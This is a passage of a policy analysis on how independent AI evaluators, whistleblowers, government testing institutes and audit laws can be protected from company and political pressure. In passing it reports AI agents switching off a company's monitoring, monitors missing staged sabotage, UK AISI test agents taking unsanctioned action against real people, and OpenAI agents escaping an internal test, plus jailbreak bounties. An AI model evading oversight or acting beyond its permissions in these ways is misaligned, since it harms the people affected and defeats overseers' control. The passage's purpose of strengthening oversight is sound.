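The three also denied leaking information to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumors that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

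OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported the company's claim that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) noted that the company was no more specific in public.

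The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the policies were clear. Both sides may be partly right, since someone can break a written rule while doing what colleagues have always done. OpenAI has not published the policies, the messages or its investigators' findings. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons to keep such things confidential, but without them outsiders cannot tell what Korbak sent METR, whether he was allowed to send it, or whether OpenAI fired the three for related reasons. METR may know part of the answer, but its own confidentiality rules limit what it can say. An outside lawyer, appointed by one of the committees that received the letter, could compare the messages with the policies in force at the time and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential details.

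Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal was similar. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he said the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers months before. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* repeats his claim that OpenAI told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he hadn't also written a memo about its security. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure. Neither case proves retaliation, but in both, an employee said he had believed that sharing information with outsiders was acceptable, and OpenAI later treated the sharing as a reason to dismiss him.

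### Protecting the evaluator's contacts

An evaluator's contact inside a company has to make dozens of small decisions about what to share. If the evaluator asks why a log has a gap, for example, the contact can answer in two sentences or send the question to the legal department. He will send it to the legal department if he thinks he could be fired for misjudging what he can share. The evaluator may still receive every document she is entitled to under her contract, but without the explanations.

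Korbak and two co-authors wrote that their former colleagues at OpenAI had become afraid to speak. No independent survey of OpenAI's staff confirms this, and the three have an interest in saying so. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back outside access. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale. METR published its tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring on October 22, although it may have done the work before the dismissals. OpenAI started its pilot with Apollo Research and others in November.

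Whistleblower law would probably not protect a contact like Korbak, because answering an evaluator's questions is ordinary work and METR is not one of the recipients listed in SB 53. The assessment contract therefore has to protect him. Corvane could authorize named employees to share anything within the scope of Larch's assessment except what is on a short written list. If a contact shared something on the list, Larch would return or delete it, and Corvane could discipline him only if he had shared it deliberately or after a written warning. Corvane should also have to tell Larch promptly if it removes a contact, and let Larch interview him afterward. Larch would then at least know that it had lost a source, and could say so in its report.

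Larch's testers should also put sensitive requests in writing and avoid asking friends at Corvane for favors. Friendships are likely in this field, since Balesni helped found Apollo Research and Wang once led a team at UK AISI. Informal exchanges between people who trust each other are useful to an evaluator, but they are also the easiest for a company to later call a leak.

### Safe harbors for outside researchers

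Many useful tests of AI models come from people who have no agreement with the developer. They need only an account, which the developer can close. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes how leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, so researchers risked a ban or a lawsuit. For example, testing whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop it from helping someone build a weapon usually means trying to get past them, which the terms forbade. The image generator Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

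In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor to deal with both risks, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The developer would make two promises to people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws:

- A legal safe harbor: the developer will not sue them.
- A technical safe harbor: it will not suspend their accounts for the research, or will at least let an independent party review the suspension.

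The second promise, not to ban researchers, matters more in everyday work because a company can ban a researcher in seconds at no cost, while suing one would be slow and embarrassing. In July 2023, many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but Longpre and colleagues found that none of the seven developers they reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

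Researchers who look for conventional security holes are better protected. Many companies promise not to sue them, and since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needed to cover other AI risks explicitly, such as bias and harmful outputs. A tester who gets Corvane's model to give advice on poisoning a reservoir would then have as much protection as one who gets it to reveal another customer's password. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on these other risks from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles were the companies' own terms and account bans,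 which an exemption would not remove.

Developers have since taken up parts of the idea. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for one that defeated its safeguards on biology. These programs pay researchers for tests that would otherwise break the terms of service, but the companies choose the participants and the subjects, and OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement is reasonable for the jailbreak itself, but if it also stops a researcher from saying that the safeguards failed, the program is a poor substitute for a safe harbor. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. No frontier developer appears to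 have made both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted for all good-faith safety research.

A safe harbor also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. If Corvane decides, it may deny protection to a researcher who embarrasses it on the grounds that he exceeded a limit on prompts. An outside panel would be fairer and would probably have few cases to hear.

Contracted evaluators need similar promises. Charnock and colleagues list legal protections among the terms to settle before an embedded assessment begins. Larch should ask Corvane to waive any legal claim over findings that Larch reaches and publishes within the contract's rules, because even a weak lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm.

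### The risk of leaks

A law that protected every disclosure made out of concern for safety would also protect people with poor judgment. Suppose an engineer honestly believes that Corvane's new training method is dangerous and posts its details online as a warning. Rivals with weaker precautions could copy the method within weeks, which would spread the danger he feared.

Sending information to an evaluator is safer than posting it, but is still risky. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and a company may reasonably want to control what its staff send there.

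These are good reasons to limit who receives dangerous details, but they do not justify letting a company punish every disclosure. Under US trade secret law, a person already cannot be held liable for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this immunity to reports of serious dangers that break no law, and to reports made to evaluators whose staff and security the government has vetted. Ines could then show Larch exactly how the agents switch off Corvane's monitoring, while the engineer who posted the training method online would still be unprotected.

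Approved recipients can also fail to pass on a report. US intelligence staff may take urgent complaints about classified programs to an inspector general, who sends credible ones to Congress through the director of national intelligence. In 2019 the acting director at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress learned of the complaint from the inspector general. An AI law should give employees at least two independent recipients, so that no single official can block a report. It should also set a deadline, as the EU directive does, after which Ines may go public without revealing the method.

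A flaw in a model affects every company that builds the model into its products, which makes it harder for a researcher to know whom to tell first. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that researchers lacked settled norms for reporting AI vulnerabilities. Conventional software security has coordinators who notify the affected companies and agree on a publication date. Governments could give an AI testing institute the same job. Until they do, a researcher has to contact each company separately, and any of them could respond by closing the researcher's account.

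## Judging a government testing body: whom it answers to and what it publishes

A government testing institute has more standing than a lone researcher because it sells nothing to developers, it can handle classified information, and a company would hesitate to sue it. UK AISI lists the absence of conflicts of interest among the reasons to trust outside evaluators, and adds that state bodies can contribute national security expertise. But a state body works for a government, which may want a particular result.

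### Pressure from companies and from politicians

A public testing body needs to be independent of both the companies it tests and the politicians who oversee it, and it can have one kind of independence without the other. Suppose a national institute bans its testers from owning shares in Corvane, an AI company, and has full access to Corvane's models. A minister could still ask the institute's head to delay a critical report until Corvane has announced its new data center. Even if no minister could dismiss the head or see a draft, the institute might soften the report because Corvane provides access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

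If Corvane cannot persuade the testers to drop a finding, it can also lobby the minister. A government feuding with Corvane may instead want its testers to be harder on Corvane than on Pellam. Political control can therefore bias a report for or against a company, and readers have to know whether the government favors that company to guess which.

An outsider can check five things, mostly from public documents:

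- **Legal basis.** If a statute created the body, only the legislature can abolish it or change its purpose. If a minister created it, the next minister can do both.
- **The head.** A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, lets a director survive an unwelcome report.
- **Budget.** A body that can't afford its own specialists and computing power will have to borrow them from developers. A politician who sets its budget every year can also punish it.
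- **Access.** The body may have a legal power to demand models and records, as the European Union's AI Office does, or it may have to ask.
- **Publication.** The law may require the body to publish, or merely allow it to. Otherwise somebody else decides.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Developers took part in its testing voluntarily. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI still lists these evaluations on its website.

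Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the new name moved the emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. President Trump later ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and in autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff kept testing models under all three names. But neither change required a new law, so a future secretary could redirect or close the center just as easily.

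The center still depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department removed the section of its website about these three agreements the same month without explaining why. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its own agreement as a collaboration to improve the science of evaluation. That description may well be accurate, but it leaves open whether Microsoft can stop a report.

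An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, kept the system voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the center's findings can decline to submit its next model. The order invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days.

### Who has led the center

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she favored Anthropic while in government. But an official who may want to work for a developer has the same reason to please it as a tester at Larch does, so a public body needs the same cooling-off rules.

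The center then had two directors within four months in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His past work at Anthropic was a conflict of interest, because the center tests models from Anthropic and its rivals. He could have recused himself from work on Anthropic, but that would have excluded him from much of the job.

The White House's motive seems to have been different. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A conflict-of-interest rule would apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google. If a government removes a director because it dislikes his former employer, his successor has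 reason to think the job depends on political favor.

The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. Fall has no widely reported ties to a frontier developer. The White House halted the center's public reports halfway through his term, so he may have left in protest, but he may also have had a better offer or a private reason. Legislators could reasonably ask him why he left.

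The head of NIST has since served as the center's acting director. An acting director has even less protection than a permanent one, and this one must also run the rest of NIST.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*'s account. The directive followed growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

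The order also gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to run a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

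Republican senator Ted Budd objected later that month. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted that leading models raise serious national security problems and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it. He also pointed out that the center had publicly shown security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid them.

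The center still published some work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model, is dated July 8, and NIST released the findings nine days later. The center also published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, practices for preparing for AI incidents, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The center and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

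As of early December, however, the center's news page lists no assessment of a named American model since the halt. Such assessments were rare even before June, and the last full ones on the page appear to be the joint reports of late 2024. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. The Chinese model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

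The reports on Chinese models include favorable findings and are not propaganda. The center called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and NIST (2026) noted that it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. But accurate reports can mislead if a government chooses which ones the public sees. Suppose a testing body examines ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious flaw in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Newspapers then report four flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. A hospital that switches to one of the ten American models as a precaution still has a 40 percent chance of choosing a flawed one.

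### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026, *The Information* reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the government said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center.

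The Associated Press followed on November 8 with a story that ran on ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, it reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

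This arrangement is harder to check because it is informal. If the law lets a minister overrule the testers in writing, a legislature or court can later ask for the document. A White House official who calls a finding "unhelpful" over the phone may leave no record, and testers who want to keep their jobs may not mention it. Cairncross's position is also awkward, since he helped order the halt to public reports and would now supervise some of the people who write them.

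The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. Trump announced the force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In September he had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests and its gutting of agencies undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

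There is a decent case for moving the center closer to the president. Even excellent testing achieves nothing if nobody with power reads the results, and Transformer complains that American vetting has little influence on outcomes. The move might also bring in money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. METR raised commitments of seven times the center's annual budget in six months. If an experienced researcher at a frontier developer costs $1 million a year, the center's budget would pay for ten.

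But the White House could get the center's advice without managing its staff. The director could brief Kratsios and Cairncross every week and send them each report when the developer gets it, while the center decides what the report says. If the White House will listen only to testers it controls, it probably wants more than information.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen the center with more money and support. A developer can gain from competent testing, so this request isn't evidence of capture. OpenAI may also prefer a voluntary federal tester to a set of strict state laws. A stronger center's independence would depend on whether it could publish a finding that OpenAI disliked.

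### UK AISI

UK AISI passes some of the same checks only because the British government has so far behaved well. The institute is part of the technology ministry and has no statute of its own. When the ministry changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Until then the institute had studied a wide range of effects on society, including whether models give safe advice. Concentrating on the gravest dangers is defensible, but a minister could make that change just by announcing it.

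The ministry also wants investment and help with public services from the companies that the institute tests. It announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day that it announced the institute's new name. A later agreement with OpenAI covered possible investment in British data centers. According to UK AISI, the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. These commitments help the testers get access, but a minister who is negotiating with a company over a data center has a reason to fear a report that embarrasses that company.

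The institute's access is voluntary too, and it describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint publications, on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. A tester who expects to write a paper with a company's researchers may judge that company's models more leniently. The institute could reduce this risk by keeping staff who collaborate with a company off the teams that test its models.

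The institute's staff often come from AI developers or go on to work for them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the institute before joining OpenAI. The institute's budget of around $80 million lets it compete with developers for some specialists, although not on equal terms.

UK AISI does much better than CAISSI on publication. In its early days it reported results for four models identified only by colors, so readers could not tell which company had done badly. It now names the models, and in April 2026 it published an evaluation of the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests going back to November 2023. According to MLex, the institute had examined more than 30 models and found ways past the safeguards of every one, although doing so had come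 to take much longer.

UK AISI has also reported an embarrassing failure of its own, which makes it more believable when it reports that a company's model did well. During a routine cyber test in 2026, its AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute released a technical report and changed its testing procedures.

Even so, UK AISI has no legal duty to publish. It also does not appear to list every model it has tested, although such a list would show readers which models' results had been withheld, without revealing methods or scores.

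| Check | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Technology ministry decision |
| Head | White House removed one director after four days; acting director since July 2026 | No term protected by statute |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Chinese models and general guidance since June 2026 | Named models, including American ones, but no duty to publish |

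The table shows that the two bodies have similar formal protection. UK AISI has a better record mostly because of its funding and because ministers have left it alone, and a new government could change both.

### When security justifies secrecy

The national security case for secrecy is strongest for cyber and biological tests. If a testing body reports that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, criminals learn which model to use and what to attack. Testers may also use classified knowledge, such as an unpublished weakness in military software, and even a score could reveal that the government knows about the weakness. Developers may also share more with a body that can keep secrets.

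These arguments don't support a general halt. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting access to a small group of organizations, two months before concern about Mythos helped prompt the American halt. Defenders who read it had some warning of what was coming. The US center still published findings on the cyber abilities of Chinese models, including ones that anybody can download and run without safeguards. If such reports helped attackers, the reports on downloadable models would be among the most dangerous to publish.

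An official could reply that these models' weights are public, so criminals can test them without the government's help, while a closed American model's abilities are still partly secret. That distinction is fair for detailed results on a model the public can't use yet, but it is much weaker once the company sells the model to millions of people, who can test it themselves.

Secrecy also protects very little when the finding isn't about weapons or hacking. If the national testing body learns that Corvane's monitoring misses eleven of thirty acts of sabotage, or that Corvane's chatbot encourages delusions, an enemy would gain little from hearing it. But if the body keeps the finding secret, parents, hospitals and legislators will go on trusting the product because nobody has warned them, and Corvane will be under less pressure to fix it.

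Who decides on secrecy also matters. The NSA's director is well placed to judge what an adversary could learn from a report, but nobody will blame the NSA if a hospital buys a dangerous model because it had no warning, so officials in that position will tend to withhold too much. A reader should therefore look for a separate decision on each report, a written reason, and a date on which somebody has to reconsider the decision. The American pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the executive order. Six months later, no assessment of an American model has appeared on the center's news page.

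### What the international network recommends

Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like its American member, the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now concentrates on the science of measurement.

Under its July 2026 guide, evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they start, and refer to that purpose when they report. They should document what each test is meant to measure and whether it does so. If they adjust the prompts or the grading, they should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records make softening harder because a colleague can see whether the testers kept changing the test until the model passed.

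But the guide excludes the interpretation of results, and no section covers when to publish an adverse finding, who may delay it or how to mark text that has been removed. A government institute could follow the whole guide and show its results only to the minister. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, another member, goes further by making openness its default and listing exceptions for dangerous material. The American halt reverses that default for American models. The network's guide may leave out rules on publication because members with such different practices would struggle to agree on them.

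Government testing bodies can still reduce the harm done by one another's silence. When UK AISI tests an American model and publishes the result, it can warn the public about risks that CAISI may not be free to disclose. This works only while American developers give UK AISI access to their models, and the White House could ask them to stop if it wanted to keep the findings from the public.

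## Writing independence into law

UK AISI can test an American model only if the developer agrees, and a private evaluator like Larch needs Corvane's consent too. A contract can penalize Corvane for withdrawing that consent later, but nobody can force Corvane to sign one. A statute can require Corvane to admit an assessor, undergo an annual audit and pay a fine if it obstructs either. The European Union and Illinois have adopted parts of this for frontier AI. Their rules are fairly strong on access, but weaker on who chooses the assessor and what the public gets to read.

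### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer has supplied too little information. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A developer with a global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

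The Act mentions access through APIs and source code. In March 2026 the Commission drafted a regulation that adds model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate with each company for such access. The draft would also let the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could track the tests. Otherwise Corvane could watch the testers at work and adjust its model to suit them.

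In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) points out that the draft did less to keep the Commission's experts independent. The Commission would consider formal ties from the previous 12 months, such as shared ownership and contracts, but these would not automatically exclude anyone. Experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest. The EU's medicines agency, by contrast, restricts experts who worked for the drug industry in the past three years.

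Uuk proposes public declarations of interests and a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation. Until August 2028, however, Uuk would let people come straight from developers without restrictions based on their past jobs, because so few others are qualified. This is too generous if it lets someone who left Corvane last week evaluate Corvane's model. She could work on another company's model instead, once she has sold her Corvane shares.

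The draft also did not require the results to be published. Uuk recommends publishing a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. Without one, the Commission could find a serious flaw and settle the matter privately with the developer.

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), which is about as many as METR employs. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026, in German).

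The EU AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about external evaluation and about incidents in which their models got into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews story, reports that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties concern models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of any model yet.

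### The EU code of practice

Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the EU's code of practice. Its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call, and found nobody suitable.

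Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer decides first whether they apply. Corvane could advertise for a team that can start on Monday and finish by Friday, then report that nobody qualified had applied. Developers have to explain to the AI Office why they used no outside evaluator, so the Office can challenge such an excuse. Keeping a list of available evaluators would help it point to ones that Corvane had overlooked.

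The developer chooses and normally pays the evaluator. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can try to prove compliance another way.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026. Under SB 315, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

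The developer picks and pays the auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. The law would still let Goodfire audit Anthropic's rival OpenAI. It sets no cooling-off period for individual auditors, who only have to list their conflicts of interest in the report.

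Auditors get all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so an auditor may have to argue that these count as materials.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each cut as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy. Unless the attorney general obtains the full text in an investigation, they could have to ask the developer for it, as a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

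The audit is also limited to whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, which include following its own framework. This gives Corvane a reason to promise little in its framework. A monitoring system that misses eleven of thirty acts of sabotage might pass if Corvane has promised only "appropriate monitoring", but would fail if Corvane has promised to catch 90 percent.

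The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. If a thorough audit costs $4 million, Corvane would save money by skipping it, although it would be breaking the law in public. The listed violations include failing to have an audit, but not obstructing one. To punish obstruction, a prosecutor would have to argue that an audit without proper access doesn't meet the law's audit requirement.

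### California, New York and the gaps in all three states

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under these laws, large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but a developer could comply by writing that it uses them "where appropriate" and then hiring none. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits.

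| Rule | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What is published | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | No duty to publish in the March 2026 draft | No regular check, though courts can review fines |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | At most a summary of the developer's own safety report | The AI Office can question the developer's choice |
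| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | Nobody |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | Normally the developer | How the developer uses outside assessors | Nobody |

The reform that worked in Gujarat changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Illinois now requires Corvane to hire an auditor but has made none of these changes, so Corvane can still look for a lenient one.

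### Licensed verifiers

Several legislatures want to license the assessors. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is an expert body with a government license to check whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe how far these plans had got by October 2026:

- California's SB 813, passed in September, lets a state agency designate organizations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
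- Connecticut started a pilot with up to five IVOs. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit.
- A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary license that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the US Congress in July, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.
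- The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, also has assessments twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct and override some state laws.

A verifier that goes easy on a client risks losing its license. But Connecticut's reward for a favorable result gives developers even more reason to look for a lenient IVO. The state can prevent this only if it checks the IVOs' work.

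Licensing can also make verifiers depend on politicians instead of developers. The Commerce Department houses the federal testing center, CAISI, which has published no assessment of a named American model since administration officials told it to pause its public reports. A verifier that publishes an unwelcome report about a favored company might worry about losing its license. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government may be better protected from political changes. A fixed license term and a right to appeal to a court would also help.

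Immunity from lawsuits has a similar drawback. It would protect Larch if Corvane sued over an honest finding, but it would also protect Larch if people sued after being injured by a dangerous model it had carelessly approved. Congress could instead block only the first kind of lawsuit.

### An overseer of auditors

American accountants were already licensed when Enron collapsed. After the collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies must pay a fee to support the board, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

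Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" for AI to follow this model, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseer examine a random selection of audits, along with the highest-stakes audits and those that draw credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new assignments. The overseer would not perform evaluations itself, and a separately governed pooled fund would choose and pay the evaluators.

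An overseer has to protect its own independence as well. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees, used confidential board information to learn which of its audits the board would inspect, and then reworked some of the files. It paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. An AI overseer would recruit from the same small pool as developers and evaluators, so it needs cooling-off periods for its staff and should keep its choice of audits secret until inspectors ask for the files.

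Illinois could add an overseer without rewriting the rest of its law. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. A modest increase in that charge could pay a second team to repeat part of every fifth audit.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the White House Accord

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal law in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

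The requirement to go to court is justified because an administration that dislikes a company could otherwise use a safety law to ban its products. Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon shows that this worry is realistic. But "imminent" is too strict a test for the problems evaluators usually find. If Corvane's monitoring misses a third of staged sabotage, nobody can say that a catastrophe is imminent. A law could still require a court hearing to ban a model, but let a regulator set deadlines for repairs and fine companies that miss them.

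The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If the final text displaced the Illinois audits, unlicensed evaluators would be a poor replacement unless another body checked them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duty. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and an independent committee of the board to receive the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding.

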